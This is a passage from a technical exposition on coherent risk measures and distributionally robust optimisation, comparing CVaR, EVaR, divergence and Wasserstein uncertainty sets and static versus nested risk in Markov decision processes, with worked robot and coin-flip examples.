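The cap on the density ratio is even more restrictive when costs are unbounded. A distribution with a heavier tail than P has a density ratio that grows without limit, so it lies outside the CVaR envelope for every α, as Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*. They object to this exclusion on the grounds that heavy-tailed losses are often the real threat in finance.

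### Entropic value at risk and the Kullback-Leibler ball

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, is

EVaR_α(Z) = inf over θ > 0 of (1/θ)(log E_P[e^(θZ)] − log α).

It is the tightest upper bound on VaR that follows from Chernoff's inequality, P(Z > z) ≤ e^(−θz) E_P[e^(θZ)] for every θ > 0. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives the expression above.

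The envelope of EVaR is a Kullback-Leibler ball, the set of distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log α. The entropic risk measure ρ_θ from the previous section satisfies E_Q[Z] ≤ ρ_θ(Z) + KL(Q‖P)/θ for every Q, so inside the ball E_Q[Z] is at most ρ_θ(Z) − (log α)/θ. This bound holds for every θ, so E_Q[Z] is at most its infimum over θ, which is EVaR. The two are equal when Q is P reweighted by e^(θZ) and normalized, with θ chosen so that KL(Q‖P) = −log α. Such a θ exists whenever α exceeds the probability of the worst outcome. Otherwise, the ball contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and EVaR is the maximum cost.

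The CVaR envelope lies inside this ball. If dQ/dP never exceeds 1/α, its logarithm never exceeds −log α, so the divergence, which is the average of that logarithm under Q, doesn't exceed −log α either. EVaR is therefore at least as high as CVaR at the same α. CVaR's worst distribution for the fast gait has a density ratio of 2.5 wherever it has any probability, so its divergence is log 2.5 = −log 0.4 ≈ 0.916, which puts it on the boundary of the ball.

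EVaR is higher than 6.5 here because other distributions in the ball have higher average costs. The infimum occurs at θ ≈ 0.355, where the five outcomes have probabilities of about 0.024, 0.034, 0.048, 0.069 and 0.825, giving an average cost of about 8.59. The fall is now 4.1 times as likely, which is more than CVaR's cap allows, but the adversary has to leave some probability on the good runs to stay in the ball.

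The same α therefore means different things in the two measures. For this gait, CVaR is 6.5 at an α of 0.4, while EVaR is 6.5 at an α of about 0.70. Both are coherent families with one parameter that run from the average to the maximum, although Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, call EVaR the unique such family. Unlike the entropic measure at a fixed θ, EVaR is positively homogeneous, because doubling every cost halves the best θ.

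A Kullback-Leibler ball around P can contain distributions with heavier tails than P, sometimes too heavy to be useful. Jin and colleagues consider an adversary who picks the distribution in the ball that makes the CVaR of the cost as large as possible. This worst-case CVaR is finite if the nominal cost is normal, but infinite if it is log-normal, Pareto or Student t, however small the ball. Costs with a fixed maximum, which are common in simulated robotics, avoid the problem.

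### Total-variation and chi-squared balls

The total-variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences |q(i) − p(i)|, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. With a radius of δ, the adversary moves δ of probability from the lowest-cost outcomes to the highest-cost one. For the fast gait and δ = 0.2, the adversary moves all the probability of the run with cost 0 to the fall, and the average cost becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 5.2.

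The adversary leaves the worst share 1 − δ of the original outcomes in place, and their average is CVaR_{1−δ}(Z). The worst-case average is therefore δ max Z + (1 − δ) CVaR_{1−δ}(Z), a formula that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) also derive in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Here it gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. This ball assigns the fast gait a lower risk than CVaR at 0.4 does, but it guards far better against the broken leg, because it lets the probability of that outcome rise from 0.001 to 0.201.

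The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²]. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of Z under P. The increase in average cost can be written as

E_Q[Z] − μ = E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)(Z − μ)],

and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is at most √r · σ for every Q within divergence r. The adversary reaches this bound with the density ratio 1 + √r(Z − μ)/σ, provided that the ratio is nowhere negative. The fast gait has σ ≈ 3.54, so a radius of 0.25 gives 3.2 + 0.5 × 3.54, or about 4.97, and the fall has a probability of 0.39.

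For the fast gait, the density ratio of the cheapest run reaches zero at r ≈ 1.23. Beyond that radius, mean plus √r standard deviations is too high, because reaching it would take negative probabilities. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) contains a formula that remains exact:

min over t of { t + √(1 + r) · √(E_P[max(Z − t, 0)²]) }.

Ruling out negative probabilities also fixes the fault in the mean-plus-standard-deviation score, which earlier ranked controller B ahead of controller A even though A's cost was never higher. At r = 1, the change lowers A's score from 3.62 to 3.577 and leaves B's at 3.579, so A now ranks slightly ahead.

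With r = 1/α − 1, the chi-squared ball lies between the other two envelopes. If the density ratio is at most 1/α, the average of its square under P is at most 1/α, so the chi-squared ball contains the CVaR envelope. Since the logarithm is concave, KL(Q‖P) is at most the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, so the Kullback-Leibler ball contains the chi-squared ball. At α = 0.4, the three scores for the fast gait are 6.5, 7.54 and 8.59.

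### Spectral and distortion measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every part of the worst share α and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the weight decline gradually:

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ w(τ) VaR_τ(Z) dτ,

where w is non-negative, never increases with τ and integrates to 1. If w is a step function, the measure is a weighted average of finitely many CVaRs, as Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, note. Other weight functions give mixtures of infinitely many. When w is smooth, CVaR_α enters the mixture with density −αw′(α), and any remaining weight, equal to w(1), goes to the plain average.

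A risk measure that adds half the average to half of CVaR at 0.4 gives the fast gait a score of 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 4.85. By a result in Gotoh and colleagues, its envelope consists of all distributions with a density ratio between 0.5 and 1.75. The lower limit requires every outcome to keep at least half of its probability, whereas CVaR alone allows the adversary to eliminate good outcomes.

A distortion function describes the same measures in terms of probabilities. Let g(p) be the integral of w from 0 to p. For a non-negative cost,

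ρ(Z) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(Z > x)) dx,

which is the ordinary formula for an average with each exceedance probability inflated by g. The envelope contains every Q that satisfies Q(A) ≤ g(P(A)) for all events A, so g gives the highest probability that the adversary can assign to an event. For CVaR, g(p) is p/α up to a maximum of 1. Coherence requires g to be concave, which follows from a declining w. VaR also has a distortion function, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at p = α and is not concave.

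The Wang transform, named after the actuary Shaun Wang, uses g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and λ > 0. If the cost is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst distribution is the same normal shifted up by λσ, and the score is μ + λσ. EVaR gives the same score for normal costs when −log α = λ²/2. For the fast gait with λ = 1, the transform gives the fall a probability of 0.56 and the lowest-cost run 0.03, for a score of about 6.6. This score is close to that of CVaR at 0.4, but every outcome keeps a positive probability.

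EVaR is not a spectral measure. In *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, Delbaen (2015) finds the spectral measure that best approximates it from one side. The paper works with utilities, but in terms of costs this is the lowest distortion measure that never falls below EVaR. Its g(p) is the highest probability that the Kullback-Leibler ball allows for an event of probability p. At α = 0.4, it gives the fast gait about 8.81, compared with 8.59 for EVaR.

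### An outcome with probability zero stays at zero

None of these envelopes can give probability to an outcome that has none under P, such as the floor giving way in a simulator where it never does. Ganguly and Křetínský added a disaster with zero nominal probability to a small example and raised its cost from 50 to 1,000, and EVaR did not change. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes the same objection to Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls, arguing that they leave out too many relevant distributions.

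For a robot, the excluded outcomes can be ordinary. A simulator that fixes the hopper's torso mass at 6 gives a mass of 7 probability zero. The adversary can make unlucky starting positions or sensor errors more frequent, but no value of α lets it make the torso heavier. If the simulator instead draws the mass at random between 3 and 9 for each run, the adversary can favour the heavy end of that range but cannot go beyond 9.

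A policy may still be protected, because its score depends only on its total cost. If the heavier hopper's total costs all lie within the range that the simulator produces, and none is more than 1/α times as likely as in simulation, then the real average cost is at most the simulated CVaR. But these conditions have to hold for the particular policy in use, and a heavier torso that is harmless for one gait may make another fall every time.

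Total variation is an exception if its definition allows new outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the restricted ball, which contains only distributions with a density ratio, from the unrestricted one. Suppose the engineer lists a sixth outcome for the fast gait, a collapsing floor, with a cost of 100 and probability zero. The restricted ball of radius 0.2 still gives 5.2, while the unrestricted ball lets the adversary move 0.2 of probability to the collapse, which gives 23.2. Total variation doesn't measure how close one outcome is to another, so the adversary can move probability to a collapsing floor as easily as to a slightly heavier torso.

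### Wasserstein balls move outcomes

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart outcomes are. If P is a pile of sand spread over the possible outcomes, the Wasserstein distance from P to Q is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to form Q. The engineer has to supply the distance between outcomes, for example the difference between two payloads in kilograms. Q can then include outcomes that P never produces, but moving probability to them adds more to the Wasserstein distance the farther away they are.

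Suppose a simulator loads a robot with 0 or 1 kg, each with probability one half. Two policies both have a cost of 1 with no load and 3 with a 1 kg load. Above 1 kg, policy A's cost rises by 2 for each additional kilogram. Policy B's cost rises at the same rate until the load reaches 1.5 kg, where the robot falls and the cost jumps to 10. The two costs have the same distribution under P, so each law-invariant risk measure, including CVaR and EVaR, has the same value for both policies.

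The two policies get different scores under a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 kg. Against policy A, the adversary can add 0.1 kg to the average load, which raises the average cost from 2 to 2.2. Against policy B, the adversary does better by moving 0.2 of the probability from 1 kg to 1.5 kg. This uses the whole budget, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and raises the average cost by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, from 2 to 3.4.

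The result is still the highest average over a fixed set of distributions, so it satisfies all four axioms of coherence. But to calculate it, the engineer must know the cost at loads that the simulator never draws. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small radii, the worst case is the nominal average plus the radius times the steepest rise in cost from any nominal outcome. That rise is 2 per kilogram for policy A and 14 for policy B. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves a similar formula for any radius when the cost is convex and the uncertain quantity can take any real value.

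With some choices of distance, guarding against nearby distributions doesn't change which policy is best. Gao and colleagues use the fact that, in one dimension, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the gap between the two distributions' quantiles. If an engineer measures distance between the final costs themselves, the adversary adds ε to every cost, and all policies lose the same amount. Measuring distance between physical quantities, such as demand, can fail in the same way. In an inventory problem that Gotoh and colleagues study, the steepest rise in cost as demand changes is identical for every order between the lowest and highest observed demand, so the best order stays the same over a wide range of radii for the ball.

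The table compares the envelopes. Its fifth column gives the highest probability the adversary can assign to an outcome whose nominal probability is 0.001.

| Measure | Envelope | Parameter | Fast gait's score | 0.001 can rise to | Shifts excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | dQ/dP ≤ 1/α | α = 0.4 | 6.50 | 0.0025 | Any outcome more than 2.5 times as likely; all heavier tails |
| EVaR | KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log α | α = 0.4 | 8.59 | 0.21 | An average log density ratio above 0.916 |
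| Total variation, restricted | Probability moved ≤ δ | δ = 0.2 | 5.20 | 0.201 | More than 0.2 of probability changing places |
| Chi-squared | E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²] ≤ r | r = 0.25 | 4.97 | 0.017 | Very uneven density ratios |
| Half average, half CVaR | 0.5 ≤ dQ/dP ≤ 1.75 | α = 0.4 | 4.85 | 0.00175 | Any outcome less than half or more than 1.75 times as likely |
| Wang transform | Q(A) ≤ g(P(A)) | λ = 1 | 6.6 | 0.018 | Any event more likely than g allows |
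| Wasserstein | Average distance moved ≤ ε | ε and a distance | Needs the cost function | Depends on the distance | Many outcomes moving far |

Every row except the last also excludes all outcomes with probability zero under P.

### Choosing the radius

Engineers commonly choose the size of the ball by collecting data and making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues object that the confidence level has nothing to do with the cost function, so there is no reason to expect 95% to produce good decisions. If P comes from a simulator, a million runs determine it very precisely but don't show how far it is from the true distribution, so the data have to come from the robot.

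Another method tunes the radius by cross-validation, choosing the value that gives the lowest average cost on data held back from the optimisation. Gotoh and colleagues consider this too narrow, because it judges a robust method by average cost alone, where any improvement is likely to be small. They propose to measure robustness separately, by the rate at which the worst-case average rises as the ball grows from nothing. They call this worst-case sensitivity, and each kind of ball has its own version:

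- For chi-squared, Kullback-Leibler and other smooth divergences, it is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 3.54 for the fast gait.
- For total variation, it is proportional to the range between the highest and lowest cost, here 10.
- For a mixture of the average and CVaR at a fixed α, it is the difference between the two, here 3.3 at α = 0.4.
- For CVaR itself, as α drops just below 1, it is the average minus the lowest cost, here 3.2.

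The last of these can mislead an engineer who chooses an α near 1 in order to be slightly cautious. That choice penalises the distance between the average and the best outcome, and the length of the bad tail has no separate effect. In the inventory problem, the shop faces 100 sampled demands, most of them small and a few very large. Minimising average cost leads to an order of 24 units. Using a chi-squared ball raises the order to 44, which shortens the tail of high costs. Using CVaR at α ≈ 0.69 instead lowers the order from 24 to 18 and lengthens that tail, so by the chi-squared standard the CVaR order is less robust than the one that minimises average cost.

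To choose the radius, Gotoh and colleagues solve the problem for many values and plot average cost against sensitivity. In the inventory problem, a chi-squared radius of 0.114 lowers sensitivity from 211 to 190, about a tenth (the paper gives 7.7%, which does not match these two numbers), but it also lowers expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3, or 22%. They suggest that when the loss of profit is this large, it may be better to change the system than to search for a better radius, and they show that a right to return unsold stock improves the trade-off. The plot does not show how wrong the model is, so choosing the radius still requires judgement.

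An engineer with only a few options can also calculate how large an error would change her decision. The fast gait's worst-case average reaches the slow gait's 4 at a total-variation radius of 0.08, where the probability of a fall rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and the probability of the best outcome drops by the same amount. The decision switches at α = 0.8 for CVaR and at about 0.98 for EVaR. She then only has to judge whether an error of eight percentage points is plausible, and a few dozen trials on the robot might help her do that.

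*Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) also describes "soft robust" optimisation, which avoids committing to one radius. It minimises the nominal average while limiting the worst-case average over each ball in a nested family. The limit can be strict for small errors and looser for large ones. This approach is related to convex risk measures, whose penalties also grow with the distance from P.

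Ganguly and Křetínský let the radius change with experience. Their agent does not know which of several environments it is in, and the radius of its Wasserstein ball is β times the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of how undecided it is. The ball shrinks as evidence accumulates, as it should if the caution comes from doubt about the model. Their bridge example is less persuasive than the idea. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is safe and then sprints. The adversary's budget penalises crawling and sprinting equally, so this threshold is the same for every β, including β = 0, where there is no ball.

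## The duality when decisions follow one another

A walking robot chooses many actions in a single run, and chance enters after each of them. An engineer can therefore apply a risk measure in two ways. Static risk applies it once, to the total cost of the whole run. Nested risk applies it again at every step, to the cost still to come. If three successive steps cost C₁, C₂ and C₃, static risk is ρ(C₁ + C₂ + C₃) and nested risk is

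ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂ + ρ(C₃))),

where each inner ρ uses the probabilities that hold given everything that has happened so far. The plain average gives the same result either way, because an average of conditional averages is the overall average. CVaR usually does not.

A fair coin is flipped twice, and the cost is the number of tails. At α = 1/2, static CVaR is the average cost over the worst half of the probability. Two tails account for 1/4 and outcomes with one tail supply the other 1/4, so static CVaR is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Nested CVaR starts from the second flip. The worst half of its outcomes is tails, so its risk is 1 whatever the first flip showed. Adding this to the cost of the first flip gives 1 for heads or 2 for tails, and the worst half of that is 2. Nested CVaR is therefore 2, as if both flips were certain to show tails.

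Static and nested CVaR both satisfy the four axioms, so each is a worst-case average over some envelope of probability distributions. Under static CVaR, a single limit applies to how much the adversary can reweight probabilities over the whole run, while under nested CVaR the limit resets at every step.

### One allowance for the whole run

For static CVaR, the representation theorem gives a set of distributions over complete runs, namely those that make no run more than 1/α times as likely as it is under P. An adversary in an MDP changes transition probabilities, however, and the chain rule of probability connects the two. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the density ratio of a run is the product of the ratios at its steps. If δ_t is the factor by which the adversary changes the probability of the transition at step t, then

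CVaR_α(Z) = max E_Q[Z], subject to δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α on every run.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) states this as Proposition 1 and describes the limit as a budget for the "number of things that can go wrong". At α = 1/2, an adversary that doubles the chance of a stumble uses its whole budget on the runs that contain the stumble. It must then keep the simulator's probabilities for the rest of those runs, because the later factors average 1 and none of their products may exceed 1. If the adversary instead makes a transition less likely, its factor there is below 1, which leaves more of the budget for the rest of that run.

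The limit of 1/α also holds partway through a run, because the density ratio after t steps is the average of the ratios of all the complete runs that continue from that point. For runs that never end, Grand-Clément imposes the same limit after every step.

EVaR also gives the adversary a budget, but the amounts used at each step are added together. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions over runs equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so static EVaR limits this expected sum to at most −log α. Because the limit applies to an expectation, the adversary can change some runs a great deal if it changes others very little.

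### The adversary may need a memory

At α = 3/4, the adversary may make each sequence of two flips at most 4/3 times as likely, so its probability can rise from 1/4 to at most 1/3. The worst distribution gives probability 1/3 to each of the three sequences with at least one tails, so the average cost is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3.

To produce this distribution one flip at a time, the adversary makes the second flip's odds depend on the first flip's result. It first makes tails come up with probability 2/3. If the first flip shows tails, its factor of 4/3 uses up the budget, so the second flip stays fair. If the first flip shows heads, its factor is only 2/3, which leaves a factor of 2 for the second flip, and the adversary makes tails certain.

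Now suppose that, after charging the cost of the first flip, the MDP enters the same waiting state whichever side came up. An adversary whose transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the time must then choose one probability of tails, p, for the first flip and another, q, for the second. It maximises p + q, and no sequence may have a probability above 1/3. Adding the two sequences with tails on the second flip shows that q is at most 2/3, and the same argument applies to p. If q lies between 1/2 and 2/3, the limit pq ≤ 1/3 gives p + q ≤ q + 1/(3q), which is largest at the two ends of that interval, where it equals 7/6. If q is below 1/2, the sum is below 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. This adversary's maximum is therefore 7/6, while static CVaR is still 4/3.

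Chow and colleagues give each δ_t one entry for every pair of successive states, and they take the expectation over a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Read literally, their equation gives a CVaR of 7/6 in the forgetful example. Grand-Clément writes the same constraint with transition probabilities that may depend on the entire history. The difference matters in the proof in the appendix of the 2015 paper, which replaces the product δ₁ × … × δ_T with a single function of the complete run, bounded by 1/α and averaging 1, and then maximises over all such functions. The proof does not show that every such function splits into factors that depend only on neighbouring states, and the worst one in the coin example does not.

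The proposition is therefore correct if the adversary can remember the past, or if the state records enough of it. CVaR is still an upper bound against an adversary without memory, so a policy with a low CVaR is still protected. But estimating CVaR by training against a memoryless adversary could give too low a figure.

### A fresh allowance at every step

Nested CVaR lets the adversary choose any next-state distribution p with p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α, regardless of its earlier choices. The problem becomes a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a set. The set is rectangular, meaning that a choice at one state does not restrict the choice at another. According to Chow and colleagues, Takayuki Osogami proved in 2012 that nested coherent risk is equivalent to a rectangular robust MDP. The nested formulation is usually credited to a 2010 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński.

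Let V(s) be the lowest worst-case cost that a policy can achieve from state s onwards, and let 𝒰(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions available to the adversary. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ max over p in 𝒰(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) },

with the sum taken over all next states s′. By the representation theorem, the inner maximum is a coherent risk measure of the random value V(s′). An engineer who writes ρ(V(s′)) in its place has the equation for nested risk.

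One number per state is enough because of rectangularity. The adversary's options from s′ onwards don't depend on how the robot got there, so neither does the worst cost from s′. The adversary also never gains by holding back at a later state to do more damage earlier, since raising V(s′) never lowers the maximum. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for V, evaluates the right-hand side in every state, and repeats with the result. If two guesses differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one round, because averages, maxima and minima cannot enlarge a difference. With γ = 0.95, ninety rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of the original. For CVaR, the greedy method from the one-stage problem is enough to compute the inner maximum.

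*Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (Achab and Neu, 2021) compares two forms of rectangularity from the literature. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for every action in every state, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, and the best policy may have to randomise. The earlier corridor example is s-rectangular because exactly one of the two corridors is wet, which is why tossing a coin helped. If the adversary could make each corridor wet with probability 0.7 separately, the coin would not help.

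Many realistic doubts about a simulator are not rectangular. If a robot's torso is heavier than expected, it is heavier in every state. A rectangular set that includes this possibility also lets the adversary make the torso heavy when the robot leans forward and light when it leans back. But Chow and colleagues note that solving a robust MDP without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

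### How much more cautious is nested risk?

The table gives the adversary's distribution over the four sequences of flips. At α = 1/2, several distributions attain the static maximum, and the table shows one.

| Flips | Cost | Simulator | Static, α = 1/2 | Nested, α = 1/2 | Static, α = 3/4 | Nested, α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
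| Heads, tails | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Heads, heads | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Average cost | | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative, because the worst can happen at every step. For example, with 100 flips at α = 1/2, static CVaR is about 54 and nested CVaR is 100. The nested adversary puts all its probability on the run of 100 tails, which makes that run 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the simulator.

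But nested CVaR is not always higher than static CVaR at the same α. At α = 3/4, the two scores in the table are equal. If the cost is instead 1 when at least one flip shows tails and 0 otherwise, static CVaR at α = 3/4 is 1, because three quarters of the probability lies on runs that cost 1. For nested CVaR, the remaining risk after the first flip is 1 if it shows tails and 2/3 if it shows heads, and combining them gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. The static adversary does better here because it saves budget on the first flip and then makes tails certain on the second, which the nested adversary's limit at each step forbids.

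Nested risk also depends on when information arrives. Suppose one spin of a wheel with four equal sectors decides both flips. The total cost has the same distribution as before, but there is only one random step, so nested CVaR at α = 1/2 falls from 2 to 1.5. Grand-Clément regards this loss of law invariance as one of the main drawbacks of the nested approach. An engineer can change a robot's score by dividing its motion into shorter time steps.

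Some models lie between the two extremes. In one that Grand-Clément calls "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", the adversary may depart from the nominal transition probabilities only a fixed number of times in a run. If it can make tails certain on ten of the 100 flips, the worst-case average is 10 + 45 = 55. Adding the number of departures so far to the state makes the problem rectangular again, so one can still solve it step by step. A more general model, k-rectangularity, allows any set whose future options fall into at most k cases, whatever has happened before. However, the policy has to observe the adversary's past choices to know which case applies, and a robot that has just stumbled, for example, can seldom tell whether the floor was slippery or it was unlucky. Grand-Clément considers this requirement an important limitation.

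### Persistent errors and rare ones

The right allowance depends on what is wrong with the simulator. Suppose the real coin shows tails with probability 0.505, and a run consists of 1,000 flips. Each tails is 1.01 times as likely as in the simulator, so a run of 1,000 tails is about 21,000 times as likely. The static envelope excludes this coin even at α = 0.001, where the limit on that ratio is 1,000. The envelope of nested CVaR with α = 1/1.01, or about 0.99, contains the coin, and the resulting score is 505, exactly the real average.

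Static CVaR can still be high enough at α = 1/2, where it is about 513 for the 1,000 flips and so exceeds 505, although the theorem does not guarantee this for a distribution outside the envelope. Nested CVaR at the same α is 1,000, which is useless. An α that is sensible for a whole run is therefore far too small for a single step.

Heavier bodies and weaker motors affect every step, so their density ratios also multiply along a run. A per-step allowance therefore describes them better than a whole-run budget, which is better suited to rare events such as a single slip. Neither adversary has to keep an unknown mass fixed throughout the run.

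### Static risk and changes of plan

A policy that minimises static CVaR may later have to take actions that look wrong at the time. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1, restated here in terms of costs, with 2 added to each so that none is negative. With probability 0.9, the run ends at once at a cost of 0. Otherwise, the agent must choose between a sure cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9.

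Before the run, the worst tenth of the probability is exactly the case in which the agent has to choose. The plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the plan to take the sure cost has a CVaR of 2, so the agent plans to gamble. When the choice arrives, an agent that again applies CVaR at 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of the remaining probability. The gamble now has a CVaR of 4 and the sure cost still has a CVaR of 2, so the agent takes the sure cost instead. Economists and control theorists call this reversal time inconsistency.

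Gagne and Dayan describe two ways to avoid it. The agent can use nested CVaR, which evaluates a later choice the same way in advance as when the agent reaches it. In a longer version of the problem, however, an agent using nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 6 to avoid a very small chance of losing 7. The agent can instead commit to its initial plan, which requires adjusting α during the run. In the example, α rises from 0.1 to 1 once the agent reaches the choice. By then it is already in the worst tenth of all runs, so it should use the plain average over everything that follows.

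### Tracking a changing α

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler turned this adjustment into a general formula. Suppose the adversary multiplies the probability of arriving in s′ by ξ(s′). Its remaining allowance on runs through s′ is then 1/(αξ(s′)), which is the allowance that belongs to CVaR at level αξ(s′). Hence

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′),

where ξ lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1 under P. For the two coins at α = 3/4, the worst ξ is 4/3 for tails and 2/3 for heads. The level after tails is therefore 1, which leaves the second flip fair, and the level after heads is 1/2, which makes tails certain.

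Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this formula. They added the current level y to the state and proposed the equation

V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

Since y varies continuously, the algorithm stores V at finitely many levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates y·V(s, y) instead of V because that product is concave in y and, for a cost with finitely many values, CVaR multiplied by its level is piecewise linear. Each inner maximum then becomes a linear program. Chow and colleagues proved that the repeated updates converge and bounded the interpolation error. They presented the method as giving the best policy for every α and starting state at once. Several later algorithms used the same equation.

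In 2023, Jia Lin Hau and colleagues published small MDPs in which the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

The formula of Pflug and Pichler is correct. If a fixed policy chooses its actions from the current state alone, the equation has no minimum over actions and reduces to their formula applied at every step, which gives that policy's true static CVaR. The problem arises when the equation is also used to find the policy. A real policy settles its later actions before the adversary chooses the worst ξ. In the equation, the minimum over later actions is inside the maximum over ξ, so the policy can adapt its later action to the adversary's choice. As in the corridor game, moving second is an advantage, so the equation's value can be lower than the CVaR of any policy. The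 optimality proof of Chow and colleagues moves this minimum outside the maximum without justifying the exchange.

For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot meets an obstacle. If there is no obstacle, the run has a cost of 4. If there is one, the robot has three options, and the table gives the static CVaR of each at α = 1/2.

| Action at the obstacle | Cost at the obstacle | Worst half of all runs | CVaR at α = 1/2 |
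|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around it | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Step over it slowly | 5 or 10, equally likely | 5 and 10 | 7.5 |
| Jump over it | 0 or 12, equally likely | 12 and 4 | 8 |

The best option is to step over the obstacle slowly. Suppose the adversary in the equation raises the probability of an obstacle from 1/2 to x. The level at the obstacle is then α · 2x = x. Walking around has a risk of 8 at every level. Jumping has a risk of 12 up to level 1/2 and 6/x above it. Stepping over slowly has a risk of 10 up to level 1/2 and 5 + 2.5/x above it. So walking around has the lowest risk when x is below 3/4, and jumping does when x is above 3/4. At x = 3/4 both have a risk of 8, and stepping over slowly has about 8.33. Stepping over slowly does not have the lowest risk at any level, so the algorithm cannot return it.

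The adversary in the equation chooses x = 3/4, which gives a value of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, but no policy achieves this value. However the algorithm breaks the tie between walking around and jumping, the policy it returns has a true CVaR of 8, compared with 7.5 for the best policy.

Godbout and Durand call the difference between a policy's true CVaR and the equation's value the CVaR evaluation gap, and they trace it to inconsistent levels. Suppose the algorithm returns the policy "walk around if the level is at most 3/4, otherwise jump". In practice, the robot reaches every obstacle at level 3/4 and always walks around. The worst case for always walking around makes an obstacle certain, which requires a level of 1 at the obstacle, but at level 1 the policy would jump. No assignment of levels can both make the obstacle certain and have the robot walk around it, so the equation leaves out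 the true worst case. The same conflict occurs in the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, where the worst case requires a level of 1 and the policy's action requires a level of at most 0.5.

Godbout and Durand also use that counterexample to show that no change to the algorithm can make it produce one policy that is optimal for all values of α. In one state of the counterexample, the optimal action is different for initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the tracked level there is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the tracked level would have to take three different actions given the same inputs. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk.

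### Tracking the accumulated cost

An older method avoids the exchange of minimum and maximum altogether. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed it in 2011, starting from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Minimising that formula over policies gives

min over π of CVaR_α(Z^π) = min over t of { t + (1/α) min over π of E_P[max(Z^π − t, 0)] }.

The minimizations over the policy and over the threshold t can be done in either order. For a fixed t, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP whose cost is the amount by which the total exceeds t. The best action depends on how much of t remains, so the state becomes the pair (s, t). After a step that costs c, the new threshold is (t − c)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs.

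In the obstacle example with t = 5, the expected excess is 1.5 for walking around, 1.75 for jumping and 1.25 for stepping over slowly. Stepping over slowly gives 5 + 2 × 1.25 = 7.5, and no other threshold gives a lower value.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, identify two practical weaknesses of this method. First, the excess counts only at the end of a run, so a learning algorithm gets no signal during the run about which actions caused it. Second, the equation for the expected excess adds no cost at any step and only multiplies the next value by γ, so repeated updates from any bounded initial guess shrink the solution to zero, which is wrong. The updates converge to the right answer only if the initial guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions, a condition a neural network cannot easily satisfy.

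Their remedy subtracts from the expected excess the amount by which the run has already passed the threshold. In terms of costs, each step then carries a charge of

max(c − t, 0) − max(−t, 0),

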